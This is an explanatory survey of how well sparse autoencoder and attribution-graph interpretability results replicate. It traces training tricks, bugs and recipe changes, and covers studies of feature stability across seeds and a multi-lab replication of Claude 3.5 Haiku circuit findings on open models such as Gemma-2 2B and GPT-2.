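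Nanda tried to interpret eight features from the 40% that respond to at least one token in 10,000, and succeeded with six. One of the six responds to headlines in title case. Another responds to phrases such as "and I" and makes the model more likely to continue with "'ll". With so small a sample, the true share of interpretable features in that group could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. He could not interpret any of the rarer features he looked at.

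### What went wrong

Nanda's first few SAEs failed because the sparsity penalty was too strong, and almost all their features were dead. The later ones had no dead features, but about 60% were ultra-rare, responding to fewer than one token in 10,000. Removing these ultra-rare features lowered the loss recovered only from 92% to 91%. In Anthropic's main dictionary, 4% of features were dead and 7% were ultra-rare.

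Nanda suspected that the difference came from his simpler way of reviving inactive features. He gave them new random weights, which he calls the lazy route. The method in Anthropic's appendix, called *resampling*, finds the features that have been inactive for 12,500 training steps. For each one, it picks an input that the SAE reconstructs badly and points the feature in that input's direction. An input with three times the loss is nine times as likely to be picked. The method also makes the feature's encoder weights small, so that it responds weakly at first and disturbs the other features as little as possible.

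Bricken and colleagues had already written that their method works better than random weights, so this information was available. Resampling may not be the whole explanation, because when Nanda later used the same settings on a two-layer transformer, he got dead features and fairly few ultra-rare ones.

The encoder weights of the ultra-rare features nearly all pointed in the same direction, and an SAE trained from a different random seed had a cluster pointing the same way. Nanda took this as a sign that the direction was something real in the transformer, but could not work out what it meant.

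Anthropic published a likely answer in *Circuits Updates* for February 2024. The transformer has a few neurons that are only weakly active on any text. Because the encoder first subtracts the constant b, it receives nearly the same number from such a neuron every time. If that number is −0.2, a weight of 5 lowers z by 1 on every input. Training uses such weights to switch off features that never become useful. Two SAEs trained on the same transformer find the same direction because they use the same weakly active neurons, and the direction doesn't represent a concept.

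Nanda also reports a bug in the code that keeps the decoder's directions at length 1. If the lengths could vary, the SAE could halve a feature's strength and double the length of its direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged but halve the penalty. Nanda had removed the part of each training step that would lengthen or shorten a direction, but had not reset the length to 1 afterwards. Both are necessary because a step of 0.1 at right angles to a direction of length 1 gives a length of √1.01, or about 1.005, and thousands of such steps add up.

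In the appendix to Anthropic's paper, Bricken and colleagues write that they first reset the lengths after every step, and that "instead" removing the lengthwise part of the gradient beforehand worked slightly better. A reader could easily and mistakenly conclude that the second procedure replaces the first. This wording may have led to Nanda's bug, but he does not mention the cause.

He did have help from Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues had discussed preliminary results with him before publication and advised him not to put many tokens from the same text into one training batch. The appendix also gives this advice and lists too many tokens per text among the causes of dead features, so he mainly learned from the conversation which of the many recommendations to take seriously. He could not store all his activations and shuffle them, so he kept a large pool, drew mixed batches from it,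 and refilled it whenever it was half empty.

Nanda's experiment tests whether the method works on another transformer. It can't confirm Anthropic's particular features, because he had no access to the network they came from. (Whether two SAEs trained on the same network find the same features is a separate question.)

### A second team with different settings

Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published very similar findings in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), a few weeks before Anthropic did. They had not copied Anthropic's method, and both teams' sparse autoencoders resemble one from a 2022 interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge.

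Cunningham and colleagues used a different setup from Anthropic's in almost every respect. They studied Pythia models with 6 and 24 layers, and trained their SAEs on the residual stream instead of an MLP layer. They used 10 million tokens, 800 times fewer than Anthropic, and did nothing about dead features. Their encoder and decoder shared one set of weights, whereas Bricken and colleagues recommend separate ones. They still found interpretable features, including one for apostrophes. When they removed it, the model became less likely to predict the "s" that often follows an apostrophe.

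This agreement is better evidence for the basic finding than Nanda's replication, because it shows that interpretable features don't depend on Anthropic's settings. The settings mostly affect how much of the dictionary is useful and how long training takes. The two teams did have some contact, though. Bricken and colleagues thank Cunningham and two of his co-authors, Robert Huben and Aidan Ewart, for detailed comments on their work.

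### Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 Small

In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), Joseph Bloom released 12 SAEs with about 25,000 features each, along with the training code. Inserting one of the SAEs raised GPT-2 Small's loss from about 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer. At least 80% of the features were alive in every layer, and 100% were alive in the later layers.

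Bloom was working in a training programme for AI safety researchers, where Nanda and Arthur Conmy mentored him. He writes that advice from Anthropic and other researchers had made training much faster, and he credits three tricks for the speedup. A week earlier, an SAE with 50,000 features had taken him 20 hours to train. One with 25,000 features now took 3 hours and scored about as well.

The first is a *learning-rate warm-up*. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step, and a warm-up starts it low and gradually raises it. Large early steps can push a feature's z below zero on every input before the feature represents anything useful. Conmy had noticed that a warm-up kept more features alive.

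For the second trick, Bloom set the starting value of b to the *geometric median* of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. For single numbers this is the ordinary median, so for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 it is 3, while the average is 22. A few extreme activations therefore hardly affect it. Anthropic had recommended this in its appendix, but Bloom writes that he and his collaborators "simply hadn't implemented it" because they had so many other ideas to try. He adds that the average might have worked just as well.

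The third trick is called *ghost gradients*. Anthropic had described it in January 2024 as a replacement for resampling. It adds a term to the loss that gives dead features a reason to change:

1. Compute the SAE's error, meaning the part of the activation it failed to reconstruct.
2. Run the dead features on their own, with eᶻ as their strength instead of max(0, z).
3. Scale their combined output to half the length of the error.
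4. Measure the squared distance between this output and the error.
5. Rescale the result to the size of the normal reconstruction error and add it to the loss.

Unlike max(0, z), which stays at 0 when z is negative, eᶻ responds to small changes in z. Raising z from −3 to −2.9, for example, increases eᶻ from about 0.050 to 0.055. Because the scaled output is always shorter than the error it should match, larger strengths tend to reduce the loss, which pushes z up until the feature is active again.

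Bloom's code contained a mistake that disabled most of this. It applied max(0, z) before the exponential, so every negative z gave e⁰ = 1, and a small change in z again made no difference. A reader noticed the mistake within about a day of publication.

Bloom found that his SAEs were still good, mainly because smaller dictionaries have fewer dead features. A correct version of the trick reduced the number of dead features further. Training time fell from 20 hours to 3 because he had halved the number of features and used 300 million tokens instead of 1 billion, which made the job about 6.7 times smaller. The advice probably gave him the confidence to try a smaller run, but at least one of the three tricks was not working as he thought.

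### Advice with a short life

Anthropic soon stopped using ghost gradients. In February 2024, it reported a bug in its own implementation, which had treated every feature as dead at the start of training. Fixing the bug made the results worse. Ghost gradients had also shown little benefit in experiments on larger models.

Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind also tried ghost gradients and found they worked less well than resampling. Multiplying the extra loss term by the fraction of features that were dead made the two methods perform about equally well.

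In March 2024, Anthropic withdrew several of its recommendations because they no longer helped after other changes and bug fixes. By April, it used neither resampling nor ghost gradients, and fewer than 1% of the features in its SAEs died. The tricks had helped with the setup Anthropic had when it recommended them, but outsiders with different code had no way to know whether a trick would help them or only made up for a fault they didn't have.

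Outside teams could also adopt a lab's advice just as the lab was changing it. Google DeepMind adopted only one of Anthropic's February 2024 suggestions, to set beta1 to 0. Beta1 controls how much the training algorithm relies on the direction of its earlier steps. Anthropic's April recipe sets it to 0.9.

The April recipe was the first to list default values for nearly every setting. In January 2025, Anthropic published another recipe in *Circuits Updates* (2025), which it hoped would be a useful starting point for external groups. This one also covers SAE variants whose input and output differ. The table compares the three sets of instructions.

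| | October 2023 | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy for dead features | Resampling | None needed | Small penalty on inactive features |
| Length of each direction | Fixed at 1 | Free | Free |
| Penalty grows with | Strength | Strength × length | Strength × length, but levels off |
| Starting value of b | Geometric median | Zero | Zero |
| Encoder's starting weights | Random | Copied from decoder | Scaled copy of decoder |
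| Inputs per batch | 8,192 | 2,048 or 4,096 | 32,768 |

Within 15 months, Anthropic had changed every entry in the table. It considered the new penalty in the April recipe the most important change. The penalty multiplies strength by length, so halving one and doubling the other doesn't reduce it. The length therefore no longer has to be fixed, which removes the step that Nanda got wrong.

The geometric median, one of the three tricks Bloom credited, is also no longer used. The warm-up Anthropic describes raises λ gradually from 0. Like Bloom's warm-up, this presumably helps by giving features time to become useful before the full penalty applies.

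### Code and libraries

People outside Anthropic also published advice and software for training SAEs. Nanda had released two trained SAEs, a tutorial and what he called a very rough training codebase. In December 2023, Conmy published *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, a post Bloom found very useful. The same month, Sam Marks released a public library for training SAEs and some trained dictionaries. An outside contributor later added ghost gradients to the library.

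Software can keep using a method after the researchers who recommended it have dropped it, but code is easier to check than prose. The reader who caught Bloom's mistake could point to the incorrect expression in the code, which would have been impossible if Bloom had published only a sentence about using ghost gradients.

Bloom also recommends plotting how often each feature responds. In a healthy SAE, most features respond to between one token in 100,000 and one in 1,000. It is a bad sign if many respond to more than one in 100, because such features improve the reconstruction but rarely mean anything. If a large group never responds, λ is probably too high. Avoiding both problems at once had previously felt to him like "a bit of an art form".

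Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made tuning easier by removing λ. In their *TopK* SAE, the user chooses a number k, and the SAE keeps the k strongest features for each input and sets the others to zero. With k = 2, feature strengths of 4, 0.3, 2 and 0.1 become 4, 0, 2 and 0. The user therefore sets the number of active features directly instead of trying values of λ until the number looks right.

Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features still died. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues started the encoder as a copy of the decoder and added a loss term similar to ghost gradients. In their largest SAE, which had 16 million features and ran on GPT-4, only 7% were dead. They released their code and a set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small, but only a feature viewer for the GPT-4 SAE.

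### Anthropic as the replicator

In 2024, Anthropic also tested OpenAI's TopK SAE and Google DeepMind's Gated SAE. The Gated SAE decides separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is. Both methods avoid *shrinkage*, a side effect of the usual penalty. In the example with the activation (3, 4), the penalty lowered the best strength to 4.95, although 5 would have reconstructed the activation perfectly.

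Anthropic confirmed that both methods reconstruct activations much better than a standard SAE with the same number of active features. This improvement is more convincing because Anthropic had put less effort into tuning them than its own method.

Better reconstruction does not guarantee better features. Anthropic found this in February 2024, when it tried a penalty that levels off for strong features. The scores improved, but the features became much harder to interpret, so it set the idea aside. This time, the researchers rated 100 features by hand without knowing which SAE each came from. They hid the examples with weak responses, which look different in the new methods and would have revealed the type of SAE. They found no clear difference in quality. Some TopK SAEs with many active features contained dozens of features that responded to more than a tenth of all tokens and made little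 sense, but SAEs with fewer active features seemed fine.

The blind rating is more careful than the check in Nanda's replication, where the person who trained the SAE judged eight features himself. Anthropic also looked separately at the features that respond most often, which the levelling penalty had produced in large numbers. These features did not seem to be a problem in SAEs with few active features per token, so Anthropic began to doubt its earlier negative verdict on the penalty. The January 2025 recipe uses a penalty of the same kind.

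### Starting from the documents alone

A competent programmer starting in 2026 could probably train a usable SAE on a small model using only public material, which includes complete recipes, working code, and trained SAEs for GPT-2 Small to compare with. Bloom estimated that a 20-hour run costs about $10. TopK also removes the setting that ruined Nanda's first attempts.

None of these cases shows that someone can train a sparse autoencoder from the documents alone, because everyone had personal contact with researchers in the field. Nanda had talked to the original team, Cunningham and colleagues had exchanged comments with it, and Bloom had Nanda and Conmy as mentors. A proper test would be to give the documents and a public model to someone who knows nobody in the field, and record where that person gets stuck.

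Outside researchers will probably have trouble deciding which document to follow. Someone who reads only the 2023 paper will implement a resampling procedure that Anthropic abandoned in spring 2024. The January 2024 note on ghost gradients now carries a warning that Anthropic has changed its mind, but copies of the advice in other people's posts and code may lack this warning.

Even the newest of Anthropic's three recipes needs some interpretation, since it recommends values of λ "around 10" in one paragraph and calls 20 a reasonable default in another. An earlier version also gave the wrong range for the starting weights, using 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of values in the input. Anthropic has since corrected this. For GPT-2 Small's residual stream, n is 768, so the original formula made the starting weights about 28 times too small. A beginner might have blamed their own code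 for the resulting problems, though an experienced researcher would probably have noticed the mistake.

Judging a trained SAE is harder than following the recipe for training it. The loss and the number of active features are easy to compute, but Anthropic's levelling penalty improved both while the features got worse. A beginner therefore has to look at many features and decide whether they are good enough. The beginner can compare them with features from the published SAEs by rating a mixed sample without knowing which SAE each feature came from.

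SAEs for large models will probably need a hyperparameter search that someone without a large computing budget can't run, even though the documents explain how to do it. Bloom expects that the learning rate, λ and the amount of training data will all need retuning for another model, and Gao and colleagues chose the learning rates for their largest SAEs by extrapolating from many smaller runs.

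## Whether a second sparse autoencoder finds the same features

An outside team can train a good SAE and get different features from the original team's. The cleanest test of whether features replicate is to train two SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights, and then compare their dictionaries.

### Comparing two dictionaries

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one SAE may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. Researchers look for counterparts by comparing directions. The *cosine similarity* of two directions of length 1 is what you get by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. It is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Here are the similarities for two tiny dictionaries, one in the rows and the other in the columns:

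| | (0, 1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(1, 0, 0)** | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **(0, 1, 0)** | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| **(0.6, 0.8, 0)** | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0 |

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. It pairs the second row with the first column (1) and the third row with the second column (0.96), which leaves the first row paired with (0, 0, 1) (similarity 0). If a match requires a similarity of at least 0.7, two of the three features (67%) have a match.

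The score depends on the measure. If two features can share a partner, the feature in the first row also has a match, with a similarity of 0.8, and the score is 100%. If we average the similarities of the three pairs instead of counting matches, the score is 0.65.

A similarity of 0.7 means that the directions are about 45° apart, which is much closer than expected by chance. Two random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream almost never have a similarity above 0.2.

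### Changing only the seed

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) reported in an appendix to *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that their training runs were robust to a change of seed, though they tried only two seeds.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found much less agreement. They trained two TopK SAEs with about 33,000 features each on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

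Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and with more features active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs that used the older sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. This may explain the earlier optimism, since the studies that found over 90% agreement in GPT-2 used smaller SAEs of the older type.

Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. Another group had used this collection to match features between neighbouring layers, and its success probably depended on the shared seed. Someone releasing a set of SAEs could easily forget to mention the seed.

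In the largest follow-up, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They then checked how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75%, but many features reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few in between.

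This 75% is not directly comparable with the 42% from Pythia, because the SAEs behind it were smaller, were trained on a different part of the network, and were matched only on decoder directions. The pairing method matters less than the small example suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues found almost the same matches whether they paired features one-to-one or let features share partners.

The type of SAE made a large difference to how many features reappeared, even on the same GPT-2 activations and with about 60 features active per token. In the table, "stable" features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and "unstable" ones in at most 5%. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

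| SAE type | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

(Another of their tables gives 44.7% and 8.0% for what looks like the same TopK setup.)

The share of unstable features also depended on the network and layer. With 16,384 features, 22% were unstable in layer 4 of GPT-2 but only 0.5% in layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B. The highest rate was 47%, in a dictionary of 65,536 features for one layer of Pythia-160M. More training reduces instability only up to a point. In the main GPT-2 setup, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

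Too little training can greatly reduce agreement between SAEs even when reconstruction barely suffers. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well, but only 2% of its features matched under a strict criterion. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. The smaller amount of data can't explain all of the 71% that didn't match, since two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens would presumably disagree on some features as well.

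### The argument for requiring consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that the field has been too quick to accept disagreement between runs. They want researchers to report agreement routinely, alongside reconstruction error and sparsity.

Their case is partly practical. Labelling thousands of features takes a lot of work, which must be repeated for every new SAE if the features change with the seed. Methods that steer a model or remove knowledge by changing particular features also assume that those features are well defined. They answer the objection that researchers should care about circuits rather than individual features by arguing that a circuit is hard to verify if its features change between runs.

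They also argue that consistency is achievable. They measure it as the average similarity between features after one-to-one matching, and their TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M reached 0.80. The share of features that matched is a different figure but probably close to 80%, because about 83% of the pairs in one comparison had a similarity above 0.58.

However, Song and colleagues tried many settings for each type of SAE and chose the ones that gave the highest agreement, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to what an outside team should expect. Their dictionary was also half the size of the one that gave 42% on the same model. They found TopK more consistent than the standard SAE, while the other two studies found the opposite. The standard SAEs that Song and colleagues trained had many very rare features, which lowered the average, so the ranking seems to depend on how each type is tuned.

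Under ideal conditions, we can expect two SAEs to agree because, mathematically, only one dictionary fits the data, apart from the order and scaling of its features. This requires enough varied data and two further conditions. First, every activation must be an exact sum of at most k directions. Second, no two different sums of this kind can give the same activation. The activation (3, 4), which the earlier example rebuilt exactly in two ways, breaks the second condition when k is 2. Real SAEs also break the first, since they always leave some error (about 11% of the variance for the TopK SAEs in GPT-2). Even if only one best dictionary exists, training may stop at a different one that is nearly as good.

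### Random networks and random directions

Replicators often check whether a person or a language model can explain the features they find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how informative this check is by training SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, which have learned nothing about language.

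A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from examples of text that activated it. The model then judged whether the tokens marked in new examples fitted the explanation. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones.

A random network still turns each token into a consistent pattern of activations, so an SAE can learn to detect that token. One feature from a random network responded to "trainers" and another to "papers", and both are easy to explain. When Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

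In trained networks, features from later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, and some of these features still had accurate explanations. Features from random networks remained mostly specific to single tokens, as Bricken and colleagues had found with a shuffled one-layer transformer. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score can't show that SAEs have learned something from a trained model. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

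*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained network but restricted the SAE. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could change only if their similarity to those values stayed at 0.8 or above. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and did about as well when the researchers used them to edit facts in the model. Their explained variance was 0.79, compared with 0.85 for normal SAEs.

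Agreement between seeds distinguishes trained models from random ones better than explanation scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although many explanations still scored highly. But agreement doesn't prove that a feature is meaningful. Nanda's ultra-rare features pointed in the same direction in two SAEs without representing any concept.

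### Why the dictionaries differ

One explanation is that the network has more real features than any dictionary can hold, and each seed finds a different selection. This would account for features that seem sensible but appear in only one SAE. Paulo and Belrose describe one that responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865, but the feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only about 0.10.

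The random-network results weaken this evidence, because a good explanation isn't enough to show that the network uses the feature. The features also can't all be close to equally likely to appear. If each had a 42% chance of appearing in another SAE, only 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%, would be missing from all eight others. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% were missing from the other eight. So if seeds do select from a larger set, some features must be nearly certain to appear and a very large number must be unlikely to.

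Differences in how often features occur could produce such a pattern. In the Pythia SAEs that Song and colleagues trained, matched pairs of the rarest features had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. Korznikov and colleagues found something similar in artificial data with 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. A TopK SAE recovered 43% of these features and three other types recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. All four types explained 71% of the variance, so the difference in recovery could not be detected from reconstruction.

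A second explanation is that some features are products of the method. The table of SAE types is good evidence for this, because the unstable share ranged from 0.3% to 9.8% even though the GPT-2 activations were the same throughout. The unstable features also have little effect on the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for the unstable ones being rarer, and this still did much less damage to the predictions. The explanations of unstable features tend to concern spelling, such as words that start with "Tor", while a typical stable feature responds to the phrase "so as to" and similar expressions.

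Song and colleagues used artificial data to show that spare capacity can lower agreement between runs even when an SAE finds all the true features. They trained SAEs with 160 features on data built from only 80. The average similarity to the true features was 0.95, but agreement between runs was 0.77. The similarity figure covers only the best 80 features in each dictionary, while the agreement figure also includes the 80 spare ones, which have no true features of their own to match.

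Matching single directions may also be too strict a test. Different sets of directions can cover the same space, just as a map can use either north and east or northeast and southeast as its axes. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features in different SAEs lie largely in the same region of activation space, though their individual directions differ. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every SAE, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

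This supports a looser criterion for groups of features, but the shared region in GPT-2 is not very specific. By their measure, it has roughly 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768. Lowering the threshold for individual features would not help much either. A language model rated how similar the explanations of paired features were on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a similarity between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, compared with 8.3 for the closest group, so most pairs that narrowly miss the threshold seem to be different features.

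No single explanation covers all the evidence. The frequent, stable features are the most likely to reflect something the network learned, since they largely disappear when its weights are random. Rare features are harder to judge, because a real but uncommon concept and an accident of training would both show up in only a few SAEs.

### "We found interpretable features too"

If a lab trains an SAE on its own network and finds interpretable features, this shows that the method can produce them there too. If a random-weight version of the network yields only single-token features, this suggests that the richer ones depend on what the network learned. Neither result confirms the specific features in the original paper. For example, Nanda's finding that six out of eight features were interpretable supports Anthropic's method but doesn't test its Arabic-script feature.

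Recovering a named feature is a harder test than browsing thousands of features and naming them afterwards, which nearly always turns up some that make sense. The replicator has to say in advance what to look for, such as a feature that responds to Arabic script and makes the model write in it, and the search can fail.

If the second SAE is trained on the same network and the original SAE's weights are available, the replicator can compare the published feature's direction with those in the second SAE. If the networks differ, the directions are not comparable, so the replicator has to run both SAEs on the same texts and check whether the two features activate in the same places.

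Another approach is to define the concept without using an SAE. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) did this for the IOI task in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They averaged GPT-2 Small's activations over sentences where the right answer is "Mary" and subtracted the average over all sentences to get a direction for that answer. They also scored how well each SAE feature picked out such sentences. A feature that responds to 50 sentences, including 40 of the 80 where the answer is "Mary", is right 80% of the time but misses half the cases.

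Editing the name inside the model with some SAEs trained on IOI sentences worked about as well as editing it with directions computed from labels. This did not require the SAEs to have learned the same directions, so being able to control a concept does not show that an SAE has recovered a particular feature.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends similar tests of cause and effect. Researchers should check whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating the feature alone produces the concept, and whether it affects anything else. The review also recommends reporting stability across seeds and describing an SAE's features as one valid approximate decomposition, not the true one.

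Stability figures would also help replicators interpret a failure. If a feature appears in 75% of SAEs, three new ones will all miss it only about 1.6% of the time, so three failures would be a good reason for doubt. If it appears in 5%, even twenty new SAEs will all miss it about 36% of the time. A replicator can't tell these cases apart unless somebody has trained enough SAEs to estimate the rate, and a paper that describes features from a single SAE can't provide that estimate.

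## Findings from closed models rebuilt on open ones

Nobody outside Anthropic can download Claude, so an outsider who doubts a claim about its internals can't rerun the experiment, ablate the same components, or train a second dictionary on the same activations. They can only repeat the method on a public model, usually a much smaller one. A failed replication is then even harder to interpret than usual, because the smaller model may lack the mechanism.

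### How to make an attribution graph

In March 2025, Anthropic reported on the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using *attribution graphs*. An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influence which others while a model processes one prompt. Making one takes five steps:

1. Train transcoders to imitate the model's MLP layers with sparse features. Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders.
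2. Replace the MLP layers with the transcoders. The imitation is imperfect, so add *error nodes* that supply whatever the transcoders get wrong on this prompt.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to every later feature and to the logit of the answer.
4. Prune the graph by removing everything that has little influence on the answer.
5. Change some of the remaining features in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

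For step 3, suppose a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 4, and each unit of strength adds 0.5 to the input of a "Texas" feature. Dallas then contributes 2. If other features contribute 1 and an error node contributes 0.5, the total is 3.5, and Dallas accounts for 57%. The contributions can be added this way because researchers hold the attention patterns fixed at their values on the prompt. The graph therefore can't explain why a head attends where it does.

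*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes the Haiku work as ten investigations of behaviours such as multi-step reasoning, planning and suppressing made-up answers. In the best-known reasoning example, Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". In the planning example, Haiku wrote a rhyming poem and had candidate rhyme words before it began the line.

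### The joint replication

*The Circuits Research Landscape* is a replication by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the interpretability company Goodfire, the non-profit EleutherAI, and Decode, which runs the interpretability website Neuronpedia. They used several implementations. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote a public library called Circuit Tracer, EleutherAI independently wrote another called Attribute, and Goodfire built its own internal version.

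The Dallas example replicated on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma activated "Texas" features and then features that promote "Austin". The graph also contained direct paths from Dallas to Austin, so the model does not rely only on the intermediate step.

In another example, Llama 3.2 1B was given the ambiguous fragment "Because the suspect changed the file". The sentence could continue with "he was arrested" if the suspect changed the file, or with "was discarded" if "the file" starts a new clause. The graph contained features for the end of a clause and the subject of a sentence. Changing these features changed how the model continued, which is the kind of test that step 5 requires.

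Lindsey and colleagues write that the mechanisms in small models are often "less 'exciting'" than those in Haiku. Replication in small models therefore tests the most surprising claims least, because a model that can't plan a rhyme can't be used to check whether Haiku does. In the rhyming examples from small models, a prompt that calls for a rhyme with "bent" activates features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", as well as one for the correct ending, "-ent". Lindsey and colleagues don't know whether the model combines these rough rules or the transcoder has split one feature into several.

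The replication is also less independent than it might appear from the involvement of five organisations. Its first two authors, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, led the original Haiku papers. Separate implementations still protect against bugs, since EleutherAI and Anthropic's fellows are unlikely to have made the same mistake, but they give less protection against a shared misreading of the graphs. Because the original authors took part, the project also can't show whether outsiders could have replicated the work from the papers alone. Their involvement does not seem to have made the write-up flattering, though, since it discusses several failures at length.

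### Greater-than, a second time

Goodfire applied the method to GPT-2, whose greater-than circuit Michael Hanna and two colleagues had described in 2023. Hanna's team reported that attention heads bring the starting year to the end of the sentence, where the last few MLP layers raise the probability of later years. They considered this mechanism fairly general. Both teams studied the same public network, so a difference between models can't explain why their descriptions differ.

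Goodfire used the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". One feature was active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11. It promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Other features promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, which is often wrong but better than guessing. Another promoted even numbers after an odd starting year, which doesn't help with the task.

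This looks more like a collection of narrow rules than a general mechanism, but the two accounts may be compatible. If one feature handles starting years from 09 to 13, another handles those from 14 to 18, and so on, a researcher who examines one prompt will find a narrow rule, while one who averages over all starting years will find a general one. The joint team suspects that the narrowness comes from the transcoders, because their training rewards having few features active at once. The team suggests comparing graphs for many starting years. Hanna was a core contributor to the joint project, so the two accounts don't come from rival teams.

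The same problem affects arithmetic. Other researchers have evidence that language models place numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, much like the small networks that learned modular addition. Attribution graphs for addition show "lookup table" features, each of which responds to particular combinations of inputs, but no helix. According to Lindsey and colleagues, transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures because they are trained to preserve information but not shape.

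For example, a network might place twelve numbers on a circle and use their angles to add. A transcoder could reconstruct every point perfectly with twelve features, one for each number, and none of them would represent the angle. Someone could still find the circle by plotting the features' directions, but only if they thought to do so.

A single graph also records only how the model handled one input, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. Sometimes it can't show even that much, because too much of the influence comes from error nodes and can't be traced further.

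### What it takes to train the transcoders

Much of the joint write-up is engineering advice. The starting problem is storage. Training usually works better on shuffled activations, but saving the activations of Llama 3.2 1B for a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes. The figure is easy to reconstruct. The model has 16 layers with 2,048 numbers each, and a transcoder needs both the input and the output of every layer. At two bytes per number, that makes

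16 × 2,048 × 2 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token

or about 131 terabytes for a billion tokens. Lindsey and colleagues recommend a smaller pool that the program refills as it goes. They also found that training without any shuffling made little difference to the final result, although it made the process less stable. The advice about mixing texts that Nanda had received for his SAEs may therefore matter less here.

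Cross-layer transcoders also need a lot of memory. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, a feature in the first layer needs 12 output directions, one in the second needs 11, and so on. One feature per layer therefore takes 78 directions, compared with 12 for ordinary transcoders. Cross-layer transcoders performed better even when both types had about the same total number of weights.

The training algorithm keeps running averages for every weight, and these take up most of the memory. The joint team found that 16-bit numbers are precise enough for the weights, but that training becomes unstable unless the averages use 32 bits. They also report that 8 bits were enough in some cases, though a newcomer would have to experiment to find out which ones.

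Dead features are a problem here as well. Anthropic's original papers include an extra loss term that revives them, but this term can keep useless features active, Lindsey and colleagues warn, so a low count of dead features may be misleading. Lindsey and colleagues recommend tracking how often each feature activates, separately for each layer, because a trend reveals problems earlier than a count does.

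Speed depends on software routines called *sparse kernels*. In the team's benchmark, only 128 of 524,288 features were active on each input, so a program that multiplies only the active ones does about 4,000 times less work. Storage format also affects speed. One standard PyTorch function took 8.35 seconds with one format and 0.87 seconds with another. Google DeepMind's researchers also found a mistake in the published formula behind a function they used to pick the strongest features. The mistake only made the function slightly slower and more accurate than requested.

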